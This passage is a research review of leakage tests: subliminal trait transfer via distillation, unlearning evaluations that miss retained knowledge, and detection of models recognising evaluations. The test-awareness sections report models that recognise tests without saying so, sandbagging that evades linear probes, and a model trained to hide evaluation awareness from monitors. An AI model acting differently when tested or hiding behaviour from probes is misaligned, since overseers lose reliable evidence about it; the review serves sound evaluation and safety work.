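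Transfer to students fell by only 46%, and the low end of the interval is a drop of one fifth. Replacing 20 random heads had no detectable effect, so the reduction came from the targeted heads. A gate based on the name would have counted 86% of the leak as removed, even though more than half of the transfer remained.

However, the sevenfold figure is the most striking comparison. For the snail teacher, the same intervention only halved the name leak, from 6.3% to 3.1%. The name also appeared only under the digit ban, but the students trained on ordinary lists. In those lists, the difference between the teachers fell by 61%, which is within the interval for transfer. So the experiment is good evidence against using the name as a score, but weaker evidence against measuring the ordinary lists directly.

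The transfer was also tiny to begin with. It averaged 0.017, which means the odds of choosing "raven" over "snail" were about 1.7% higher for the raven teacher's students. All the experiments in the table used Qwen3-4B, number lists and this one pair of animals.

### Screening the data and testing the student

Madl examined which tests can detect a hidden trait before anyone trains a student, and which can afterwards. His screening score, coverage, is the cosine of the angle between the student's first training step and the teacher's displacement, Δ. It is 1 if the step points straight at the teacher and 0 if the step is at right angles to Δ.

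Coverage closely tracked the student's accuracy in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. The student learned to recognise digits even though it never saw one in training and only copied some unrelated outputs of the teacher on random noise.

It was not a reliable screen for language models. In one experiment, the teacher favoured a commercial name, which Madl left out of the student's training objective. The student's average probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its original level.

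The name leaked through similar words. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its internal state, h, and that word's output vector, w. Training that favours a neighbouring word n shifts h toward wₙ, which changes the missing name's score in proportion to wₙ · w_name. If the two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.8, the name's score rises by 80% as much as its neighbour's.

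This route does not require the teacher and student to share starting weights, so a coverage score, high or low, does not show whether traits can pass through it. Testing the finished student for words with unusually high probabilities can detect the route. Madl then blocked it by making the name's output vector perpendicular to its neighbours' vectors. Random changes of the same size did not block it.

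Testing the finished student can also miss a trait it has acquired. Madl trained students on a teacher that tended to agree with false statements, but left the words that signalled agreement or correction out of the training objective. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, and four audits, which had no particular word to look for, failed to detect it in two families of models. Madl found no validated way to screen for any of the naturally occurring routes he tested in language models, and warns that a test used on the wrong kind of route can give false assurance.

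### Filtering by influence

A developer could remove the training examples that contribute most to the trait instead of looking for visible traces. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* For each number, they compared the change that training on it would make to the model's weights with the change that would make the model answer "dog" when asked for its favourite animal. If the two changes point the same way, training on the number should make that answer more likely.

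The researchers tested three versions of this method on three models. The most accurate version worked well for dogs on Qwen2.5-3B. Training on only the 30% of lists it ranked highest produced the full effect, while students trained on only the lowest-ranked lists chose dogs less often than the original model did. This version worked less well for elephants. On Olmo-3-7B, ranking whole lists worked for dogs, but none of the methods was clearly better than chance for the other animals. Some of the Olmo runs were unfinished when the researchers published.

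Ranking individual tokens was more reliable, which suggests that a few tokens scattered over many lists carry most of the signal. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier identified such divergence tokens by checking where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Filtering these out worked best overall in Weckbecker and colleagues' tests. In Kim and Choi's experiment, leaving out the 12% of tokens where the teachers differed most reduced transfer to 14% of its usual level. But finding these tokens requires other teachers to compare with, and using the influence methods requires knowing which trait to look for.

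Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* for why single examples are hard to judge. They scored each list by how much more likely it was under the biased system prompt than under neutral ones. This score correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27 with the effect of training on that list once. When they sorted the lists into ten groups and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the groups' scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with the students' drift towards the trait. Averaging over groups raises a correlation by itself, but the result is consistent with a signal that is negligible in any one list and accumulates over thousands.

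### How brittle the effect is

Most experiments on open models use low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the model's own weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Vo and colleagues cite *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also found the effect to be reliable only with low-rank training, but they consider this dependence part of the mechanism rather than an artifact.

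Kim and Choi trained all the weights and still found transfer, with an effect more than eight times its standard error. Full training may therefore weaken the effect without eliminating it, although a 1.7% change in odds matters little in practice. Low-rank training takes little compute and is widely used, so an effect confined to it would still be worth testing for.

The effect also depends on context. Schrodi and colleagues found that it weakened when they reworded the student's prompts. Like Nief and colleagues, they also report that it can disappear when the system prompt differs between training and testing. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models than within one model.

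A trait that disappears from a student's answers may still be present in the student. Vo and colleagues trained a chain of ten students, each a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on number lists generated by the previous model. The original teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first student did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, averaged over three chains. The untrained model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. Two of the three chains started from teachers that the researchers had chosen because most of their lists passed the filter, so the rate of decline may not be typical.

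When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal values were still shifted in the owl-loving teachers' direction on every question. The researchers then added a tenth student's average shift to the untrained model's internal values, and that model mentioned owls even without the system prompt. A keyword test run without the system prompt would have given all three students a perfect score.

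### Suppressing the trait

Liu and colleagues reduced transfer by estimating the direction in which a trait moves the student during training and penalising any movement outside a narrow band along that direction. In one test, the share of malicious responses fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. Because the penalty applied to the estimated direction and not to the responses, this fall is separate evidence that the method worked. Calibrating the penalty requires knowing the trait in advance. Liu and colleagues also cite a related method that suppressed misbehaviour, but the behaviour later returned, possibly by another route inside the model.

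In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find a trait without first knowing what it is. They have one teacher write datasets for several different tasks and train a separate student on each. A trait should change every student's weights similarly, while the skills for each task should change them by different amounts. Dividing the average change in each direction by its variance across students therefore identifies the trait.

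Suppose four students move 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 units in the trait direction, and 2, 2, 8 and 8 units in the skill direction. The average movement is 1 unit for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the plain average points mostly in the skill direction. The variances are 0.01 for the trait and 9 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives the trait a weight of 100 and the skill a weight of about 0.6.

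The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, using low-rank training on ten tasks, including news summaries and lists of minerals. For each task, they estimated the trait's direction from the other nine and subtracted some of it from the student's weights. In every case they report, some amount of subtraction removed the animal preference without harming performance on the task. Subtracting far too much made the student mention the animal even when answering unrelated questions, so a developer can use this to discover an unknown trait.

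The same system prompt produced the trait in all ten tasks, which favours a method that looks for consistency across tasks. Egan and colleagues did not test traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as the tendency to agree with false statements, which Madl's audits did not detect. They advise choosing the smallest subtraction at which a behavioural test no longer detects the trait. As with a probe used in training, the final check needs a new test, with different questions and preferably different system prompts.

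## Low scores on a model's answers when the information stays inside the model

Two common evaluations use a model's answers to measure what it has stored or recognised, so they can miss information that doesn't appear in those answers. One checks whether a model still stores data that its developer tried to remove. The other checks whether a model can distinguish a test from real use.

### Forget accuracy and the retrained model

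People may ask a developer to delete their data after a model has trained on it, and retraining from scratch for every request usually costs too much. With machine unlearning, the developer instead updates the trained model to remove the influence of the chosen data, called the forget set. The remaining training data is the retain set. The usual leakage score is forget accuracy, the share of the forget set that the model still gets right. Developers want low forget accuracy and high retain accuracy, which shows that the update has not damaged the model.

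The standard for success is a reference model trained in the same way on the retain set alone. This model can still answer many questions about the forget set correctly, even though none of its correct answers come from training on that data.

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, trained models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images and tried to make them forget 100 of those questions. The original models answered 95% to 100% of those 100 correctly. Reference models trained on the other 900 questions still answered 77% to 85% of them correctly, because a model can work out some of the answers from what it learned elsewhere. A model that scores near zero on the 100 questions is therefore a poor match for one that never saw them.

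The researchers measured the mismatch by adding two differences:

D = |forget accuracy − reference's forget accuracy| + |retain accuracy − reference's retain accuracy|

For example, one original model scored 99% on the forget set and 95% on the retain set, while its reference scored 81% and 96%. The distance D between them is 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19. Suppose an unlearning method reduced forget accuracy to zero without changing retain accuracy. D would then be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so the model would be more than four times as far from the reference as before unlearning. It might also leak in a new way, since anyone who noticed that it always got certain questions wrong could guess which data the developer had removed.

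Khan and colleagues produced 234 unlearned models by applying six unlearning methods at three learning rates. The learning rate sets how strongly each training step changes the model. For the LLaVA model at the lowest rate, ranking the methods by forget accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by D. At the highest rate, the two rankings were exactly opposite on one set of questions and nearly opposite on the other. The method with the lowest forget accuracy at that rate was the farthest from the reference.

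Strong updates had also damaged many of the models, and 64 of the 234 had a retain accuracy below 70%. Among the other 170, a lower forget accuracy usually meant a closer match, mainly because most still scored at or above the reference. So forget accuracy can be useful under moderate pressure, but a developer needs the reference's score to know when to stop.

Membership inference has the same problem when testers assume that lower is always better. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) ran a membership attack on image classifiers. The attack scored 81.1% on the original model and 26.3% on a model retrained without the forgotten class. It scored 4.2% and 4.9% after unlearning with two methods, Amnesiac and SSD, so by this score both unlearned models look more private than a model that never saw that class.

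### Forgotten classes in the last layer

An image classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer uses these features to give every class a score, and outputs the class with the highest one. A developer who wants the model to forget trucks could subtract 1,000 from the truck score. The model would never answer "truck" again, so its forget accuracy would be zero, but its features would not change.

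*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) found that after several published methods were applied, the last layer's weights for the forgotten class no longer lined up with that class's features, while the weights for the other classes still did. The paper also proved that, for a model whose features form tight clusters by class, changing only the last layer is enough to bring forget accuracy close to zero while preserving retain accuracy. In its experiments, existing methods scored about as well on the usual measures when they changed only the last layer as when they changed the whole network.

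They then trained a new linear probe on the unlearned model's features, much as Elazar and Goldberg had done with a frozen encoder. The table shows how often the probe recognised images from the forgotten classes. Forget accuracy in these experiments was at most 5.5% for the four unlearning methods, and usually below 1%.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class removed | CIFAR-100, 1 class removed | CIFAR-100, 10 classes removed | Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes removed |
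|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| Random-label | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |

The contrast between 0% and 92.5% exaggerates the leak, because a probe trained on the features of the retrained model, which had never seen the class, was still right 77.4% of the time. Features that separate cars from ships evidently help to separate trucks too, once the probe has some labelled trucks. The fair comparison for Random-label on CIFAR-10 is therefore 92.5% against 77.4%, a difference of about 15 points.

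On that task, the probe did no better on the SCRUB and NegGrad+ models than on the retrained model. With one class removed from CIFAR-100, it did no better on any of the four methods' models. The evidence against the methods is strongest in the three experiments where they had to remove several classes at once. In all three, the probe did better on every unlearned model than on the retrained one, and on Tiny ImageNet it was right nearly twice as often.

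Gao and colleagues propose setting the last layer's weights for each class to the average of that class's features during unlearning, so that changing the last layer alone cannot lower the score. This reduced what the probe could recover. However, it also shifts the optimisation pressure onto the features, so a developer who adopts it would need another test for those.

### How closely unlearning matches retraining

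Two models retrained without the forget set will differ by chance, so a single reference model doesn't show how much difference is normal. Yong and colleagues trained ten reference models with different random seeds, plus an eleventh to check the comparison. They scored how similarly two models arrange the same images relative to one another, with 1 meaning identically.

On images of the forgotten class, the eleventh model had an average similarity of 0.80 to the ten references. The original model scored 0.58 before unlearning. SSD, SCRUB and Amnesiac all had a forget accuracy of 0% and a retain accuracy above 97%, but their similarities were 0.60, 0.52 and 0.09. SCRUB and Amnesiac therefore left the model less like a retrained one than it was at the start. Two versions of POUR, a method designed to change the features as well as the answers, scored highest among the unlearning methods, at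 0.63.

A low similarity shows that a method has not reproduced retraining, but not that the information is still there. Amnesiac may have scrambled the features of the forgotten images so badly that they reveal less than a retrained model's would. UNSIR produced the lowest similarity, 0.02, but it also damaged the model so badly that retain accuracy fell to 28%. To find out whether information remains, a tester needs a probe or an attack. Yong and colleagues also fine-tuned unlearned models on a small part of the forgotten data and report that the mismatch with retraining makes the models recover the class faster.

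Khan and colleagues also found that the six methods mostly brought a model's accuracy closer to that of the reference, a model that had never seen the data, without making its activations more similar. Of the 170 undamaged models, 132 were closer to the reference's forget and retain accuracy than the original model was. But 159 were farther from the reference in their activations than the original model was, typically by 13% to 31%.

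However, the original and the reference were unusually close because they had trained with the same seed on data that was 90% the same, so any further training might have moved a model away from the reference. Yong and colleagues' design includes a second reference with a different seed, which shows how much distance is ordinary. Khan and colleagues trained only one reference for each combination of model and question set. They acknowledge that the distance may partly reflect the size of an update and not its direction.

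### Recovering the forgotten answers

Someone who can only question a model cannot attach a probe to it, so hidden features matter to that person only if they affect some answer. Khan and colleagues tested this by reordering the answer options. With ordinary training, they found no sign of hidden knowledge, and the unlearned models recovered about as often as the references. But these models had mostly memorised particular questions with the options in a particular order.

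The researchers then trained LLaVA with the answer options in four different orders, so that it learned their content. After unlearning, they selected the forget questions from ScienceQA, a school science question set, that each model now got wrong in the original order. The unlearned models answered 25% of these correctly in every other order tested, compared with 6% for the reference. Because the reference took the same test, the 19-point difference is good evidence of a remaining leak. The gap was much smaller on the other question set, MMBench, where the figures were 9% and 7%.

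*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used a more persistent attack, an automated search for prompts that recover unlearned answers. It tested the search on language models that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors, from the TOFU benchmark, and on models that had unlearned hazardous biology, using 100 multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark.

| Test | Answers recovered with the original questions | Answers recovered by the search |
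|---|---:|---:|
| TOFU, 400 questions | 0% to 4.75% | 8.25% to 60% |
| WMDP biology, 100 questions | 21% to 32% | 31% to 93% |

The ranges cover seven unlearning methods on TOFU and six on WMDP. In both tests, a developer who used only the original questions would have seen scores at or near those expected from a model without the knowledge.

The WMDP figures are hard to interpret because the search might make even a model without the relevant knowledge pick the right letter. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, and ten independent guesses include a correct one 94% of the time. The search could try more than 4,000 prompts per question and used the correct answer to choose among them. Drawing up to 1,000 answers without adapting the prompt recovered only 24% to 66%, so the models' answers were far from independent guesses, but the search could still have steered them to the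 right letter. The main results cover only unlearned models. Running the same search on a model that had never seen the data would show how much of the recovery comes from information left in the unlearned models.

The TOFU results are more convincing because a model is unlikely to produce an invented fact in free text by luck. They also show how the standard scores can mislead a developer choosing between methods. SimNPO scored slightly better than a related method, NPO, on all three standard measures of forgetting. But the search recovered 60% of the answers from the SimNPO model and 36% from the NPO model.

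### Errors that make unlearning look successful

An unlearning test will give a good score to a model that never learned the information. As a positive control, Khan and colleagues therefore required the original model's forget accuracy to exceed the reference model's by at least 15 points before they used a test.

Two realistic coding errors removed this difference. In one, the model trained for a single pass through the data, and in the other, it trained on the question as well as the answer. Both runs finished normally and gave no warning, so a developer could have gone on to "unlearn" information that the model did not have.

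The rule for marking answers can also hide the difference. Some testers accept any output that contains the correct letter. When Khan and colleagues used this rule and left the options out of the prompt, an untrained model scored 87% for the correct letters and 84% for deliberately wrong ones. With properly trained models, the rule reduced the gap between original and reference from 18 points to 4 on MMBench and eliminated it on ScienceQA.

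MMBench also repeats its questions with the options in different orders, so its 4,377 rows contain only 1,175 distinct questions. In a random sample of 1,000 rows, about half of the forget questions have a copy in the retain set, so the model keeps training on questions it is supposed to forget. This error makes unlearning look worse instead of better, but it also makes the score nearly meaningless.

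A tester can check leakage scores by trying them on models with known histories. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for thirteen measures of forgetting, using models built with controlled exposure to the target knowledge. A statistical comparison with a model trained only on the retain set was best at telling these models apart, but it did less well when the researchers compressed the models or retrained them on some of the forgotten data. BLEU, a simple count of overlapping words and phrases, was the most reliable overall, so a crude score may be a suitable choice if someone has validated it for the task.

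### Three measures of test awareness

In tests of a model's behaviour, the secret may be that the model is being tested. The model is then the observer, and the channel is everything the tester shows it, including the task, the files and the replies from simulated users. If the model can detect the test, its good behaviour there may not predict what it will do in real use.

Researchers measure this leak in three ways:

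- Stated awareness is the share of runs in which the model mentions a test, in its answer or its written reasoning, without any question about it.
- Awareness when asked is how accurately the model distinguishes tests from real use when the tester asks it to.
- An internal difference is a difference between the model's activations on tests and on real use, which researchers usually look for with a probe.

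These measures can give different results. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A question about testing may prompt the model to notice clues it overlooked during the task. A probe may detect a difference that has no effect on what the model does.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated awareness of being tested with their awareness when asked. They gave four models the role of a research assistant at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of runs without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

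The leak had roughly halved by this score. But when the researchers asked the models to tell the sabotage tests from real use, Opus 4.5 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5, by two to three percentage points in some settings. The fall in remarks therefore did not come from a weaker ability to spot the tests.

The researchers also tried to remove the clues. They built an imitation of Claude Code, a programming assistant, and ran it on tasks from the institute's own use of the real one. When shown a real session and an imitation, the best model identified the imitation 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. Every model the researchers compared still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real sessions. A realistic environment cannot disguise an unusual task, although Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the task would arouse the same suspicion in real use.

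### Editing a test until the remarks stop

A tester who sees a model remark on a test will naturally want to fix whatever prompted the remark. Some fixes do reduce the leak. But if the tester keeps editing and judges each version by how often the model mentions testing, the remarks become a score under optimisation pressure. Ignoring mistaken remarks, the score is a product:

rate of remarks = rate of recognition × share of recognitions that the model states

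An edit can lower either factor. Consider a test with two possible edits, using invented figures:

| Version | Recognition | Share stated | Rate of remarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original test | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| With more realistic files | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| With a request for brief reasoning | 60% | 10% | 6% |

The realistic files halve the leak, while the request for brief reasoning leaves it unchanged. A tester who keeps the version with the fewest remarks will choose the request for brief reasoning, even if the model conceals nothing.

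Discarding the runs with remarks has a similar effect. In the original test above, 30 of every 100 runs contain a remark, and in another 30 the model recognises the test without saying so. Discarding the first 30 lowers the rate of remarks to zero, but the model still recognises the test in 30 of the remaining 70 runs, or 43%.

Petri, the testing tool that Souly and colleagues built on, can do this automatically. A second language model runs the test, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach if the tested model mentions testing. Souly and colleagues note that the tool may find a branch where it fails to detect awareness, rather than one without awareness. They expect the effect to be small with current models because the pressure is slight. They also report how often any branch, including discarded ones, contained a remark about testing, so discarding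 a branch cannot improve that figure.

Remarks about testing can also become rarer from one model to the next. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), the institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned testing in 2.3% of runs, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the institute asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5%. A developer who looked only at the remarks would have reported an improvement. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a falling rate of remarks looks the same whether a model recognises fewer tests or has stopped mentioning them.

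### Probes for test awareness

One remedy is to examine the model's internal activations instead of its remarks. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined both in six open models from four families. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts, which stated that the model was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the activations to get a direction, and the probe measured how far a new prompt's activations pointed along it.

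The probe separated real user messages from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. The researchers also generated 3,000 answers per model to MASK questions and had another model rate how clearly each answer said that the model was aware of being tested. At least 93.9% of every model's answers received the lowest rating. The correlation between the probe's score and the rating never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and their mutual information was below 0.04 nats (about 0.06 bits).

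This looks like widespread awareness that the models rarely state, but the weak relationship could have other explanations. One is that almost every rating is zero, which leaves the probe very little to predict. For Nemotron, one of the models, only 0.17% of answers had a rating above zero, so even a perfect probe could have only about 0.02 bits of mutual information with the ratings. Another is that the probe may not measure recognition at all, which would fit the finding that its correlations were mostly no higher than those for random directions.

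An intervention provides a better argument for the probe. In four of the models, the researchers pushed the activations towards the evaluation end of the direction while the model wrote. The average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction influences whether a model talks about testing. The intervention doesn't show whether the model uses the direction to recognise an ordinary test.

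### What the probes detect

A probe's score is also a proxy, and it can be high for the wrong reason. Benchmark questions usually have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, while real users write more freely. A probe trained to distinguish benchmark questions from users' messages may learn only to detect the format.

Devbunova (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* by varying format and purpose separately. She trained a standard probe on benchmark questions and real user messages of similar length. She then had another model rewrite user messages as benchmark items, and took opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests in casual language. She trained a second probe on all four kinds of text. The table shows how often each probe classified a text as a test.

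| Text | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was detecting format. Rewriting the user messages in an academic tone without changing their structure barely affected the probe, so it was not responding to formal language.

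Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned to recognise the purpose of a text seems too generous. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to show that it belongs to a test, and the probe had trained on other lines from the same benchmark, so it may have learned only what that benchmark looks like. When she tried both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks that neither had trained on, they classified none of the prompts as tests. Her experiment is convincing about the standard probe, but it doesn't show that the second probe works.

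The same doubt applies to the six-model study. Its probes were built from explicit statements about the listener, which avoids training them on format, but their AUC measures how well they separate user messages from MASK questions. Part of that separation could reflect differences in how the two sets are written.

Probes can also depend on the remarks they are supposed to replace. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for three other behaviours, namely deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), flattery of the user, and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, whether in the system prompt or the model's reasoning, lowered AUC by 0.08 to 0.38. On models trained to show the behaviour without mentioning it, the AUC for sandbagging was 0.51, barely above chance, compared with 0.89 before the filtering. If probes for test awareness have the same weakness, they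 will fail when a model recognises a test without saying so, which is when testers need them.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to measure that failure directly. Nobody knows, for a given prompt, whether a model silently recognised a test, so they trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognised one, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers, although the model mentioned a test question in only 17% of runs. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, the sign appeared in 5% of answers, and in 94.3% when the system prompt described the conversation as an evaluation.

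The researchers then tried to use the model's activations to predict the sign before it appeared. They used ten probes and two newer kinds of tool, one that translates activations into words and one that answers questions about activations. None consistently beat chance.

All the tools were built on the original Qwen model, so the extra training may have moved the signal somewhere they did not measure. The sign is also an imperfect label, since it seems to depend heavily on whether a prompt resembles an exam question. But that should have made the task easier, because such prompts have obvious features that a probe can detect.

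## When a leakage gate can be relied on

In most of the cases so far, a low score meant only that some attack had failed, and a better attack might have succeeded. A gate is more reliable when it checks something that limits every attack, or every attack of a stated kind. Where no such limit exists, testers have to rely on attacks, but they can design the test so that a pass is evidence against leaks of a known size.

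### Proofs that limit every attack

Differential privacy provides such a limit. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set A of possible outputs:

P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

If ε is 1 and δ is 0, any output is at most e (about 2.72) times as likely with a given record in the dataset as without it. An adversary who starts with even odds that the record is in the dataset can therefore have odds of at most 2.72 to 1 after seeing the output, a probability of about 73%. The maximum probability is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 95% at ε = 3.

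The guarantee holds whatever the adversary's computing power or background knowledge, so nobody has to guess which attack to test. It also holds under optimisation pressure. A developer can filter, edit or select the outputs without weakening it, as long as they don't use the private data again to do so.

But the definition protects single records, and a patient with ten hospital visits may have ten records. At ε = 1 per record, that patient's protection is only ε = 10, which allows near certainty. The ε values of separate releases also add up, so two releases at ε = 1 can amount to ε = 2, which raises the limit from 73% to 88%.

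The allowance δ can also permit complete exposure. Suppose a system publishes each of 60,000 records in full with a probability of one in 100,000, and publishes nothing else. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001, yet it has about a 45% chance of exposing at least one person.

### Checking the proof with an attack

As with the security proofs for masked chips, the guarantee depends on the real system matching the assumptions. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) examined a published training method whose code did not match them. The method, Backpropagation Clipping, trained a classifier of handwritten digits to 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21, which would have beaten the state of the art by a factor of 30.

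The researchers added one mislabelled image, with a checkerboard pattern in its corner, to the 60,000 training images. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a model had trained on the image whenever its loss on the image was below 2.64. This guess was right for 4,922 models and wrong for 174. If ε were 0.21, a test that made 174 wrong guesses should make at most about 216 right ones, apart from random variation. After allowing for that variation, the researchers were almost certain that ε was above 2.79.

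The attack's average accuracy would not have exposed the error, because its guesses were right only 52.4% of the time overall and an ε of 0.21 allows up to 55.2%. The attack rarely flagged a model, but about 97% of the models it flagged had trained on the image.

The code mistakenly added 4,096 times too little noise. The training loss was an average over batches of 4,096 images, so each image's influence was already divided by 4,096 when the code limited it. The code then divided the limit by 4,096 again when it set the noise. Adding the right amount of noise made the model much less useful.

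A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an attack gives a lower one. If the lower limit is above the upper, something is wrong with the proof, the code or the test. If the two do not conflict, the guarantee still rests on the proof alone. Tramèr and colleagues point out that failing to expose a leak with their image would not have confirmed the model's privacy, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible image. They also estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the privacy claim at 99% confidence.

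Such errors are common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records what each noise-adding step produces. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, but substitutes the recorded results at those steps. Only the inputs to the noise-adding steps should differ between the two runs. Any other difference means private data has reached a part of the program that should not depend on it. The tool also checks whether those inputs differ by more than the program's declared maximum, which determines how much noise is added.

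One library removed extreme values from its data and set the noise accordingly, but then calculated the result from the original data. Another took its list of possible classes from the data, so a single patient with a rare diagnosis could add a class to the list. A third ran two noisy procedures on the same column but counted only one against the privacy budget, so its true ε could be 2 when the claimed ε was 1.

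Cebere and colleagues stopped auditing each implementation once they had found a bug in it, so it may contain more. They also warn that a clean result does not prove a program correct. The tool tests particular pairs of datasets, and it may miss an error that occurs in one run out of 10,000.

Attacking a whole training procedure takes more computation, so some researchers try to audit the procedure in a single training run. They take a known set of records, include some in the training data, and guess from the finished model which ones were included. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) cites experiments in which, for some algorithms, this method seemed unable to reach the true ε even with large samples. A low estimate from such an audit may therefore reflect a limit of the method rather than a small leak.

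A developer who has a proof, and an audit that does not contradict it, can say that no attack on the output will exceed the limit set by ε and δ, unless the code contains an error that the audit missed. The noise needed to meet that limit makes the output less accurate.

### Guarantees against linear probes

Differential privacy protects single records, so it does not stop a representation from revealing an attribute of the person it describes, such as gender. A developer can get an exact guarantee for attributes against linear predictors, which multiply each number in a representation by a fixed weight and add the results.

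*LEACE* (2023) proves that if the average representation is the same for every value of an attribute, no linear predictor of that attribute can have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The converse also holds, and the theorem covers all convex losses, including log loss.

If every group has the same average representation, a linear predictor can do no better than giving everybody the same prediction. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. For a linear predictor, that average prediction is its prediction for the group's average representation, which is the same for every group. Giving everybody that one prediction therefore does at least as well. Conversely, if the averages differ, putting a small weight on the difference lowers the log loss.

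The method, also called LEACE, first rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the directions correlated with the attribute and reverses the rescaling. Of all linear edits that give each group the same average representation, it changes the representations least in mean squared distance. In a test on short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, while the accuracy of an existing profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

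A representation can meet this guarantee and still reveal the attribute completely. Suppose it consists of two numbers. If the attribute is "yes", they are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability, and if it is "no", they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), also with equal probability. Both groups average (0, 0), so when "yes" and "no" are equally common, no linear predictor can get its log loss below 1 bit, the loss from always giving each answer a 50% chance. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no".

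Even a linear rule can beat chance here if the tester scores it by accuracy. For example, a rule that answers "yes" only when the numbers add up to more than 1 is right for three of the four points. The theorem does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A developer who uses accuracy as the leakage score therefore cannot cite the theorem as proof that the score will be 50%.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much nonlinear attacks recover in practice. They applied LEACE to face representations from four image models, using 85 pairings of a permitted task with an attribute to hide. A linear probe trained and tested on the photographs used to fit LEACE had an AUC of exactly 0.5 every time. On photographs of new people, the average AUC was 0.54 to 0.55 for a linear attack and 0.86 to 0.90 for a small neural network, depending on the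 model.

A score of exactly 0.5 is useless as a gate because LEACE produces it by construction, however much a nonlinear observer can learn. Linear attacks on new people score slightly above 0.5 because LEACE equalizes the averages only in the data the developer used to fit it, and they differ a little elsewhere.

The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole, not groups of people who share some other label. Parikh and colleagues found the same weakness when they made groups look alike overall. A study by He and colleagues tried to hide whether a chest X-ray showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment, while keeping the signs of a collapsed lung. After LEACE, an attack that used only the representation detected tubes with an AUC of 0.80. The diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.89, because tubes are a treatment for collapsed lungs, so a gate that compared these two figures would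 have passed the release. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect which patients with the same diagnosis had tubes, with an AUC of 0.77.

Erasing the attribute within each diagnosis left that figure at 0.77 because the attack was nonlinear, but it preserved much more of the useful information. A linear classifier detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.91 before erasure, 0.73 after LEACE and 0.87 after the within-diagnosis version.

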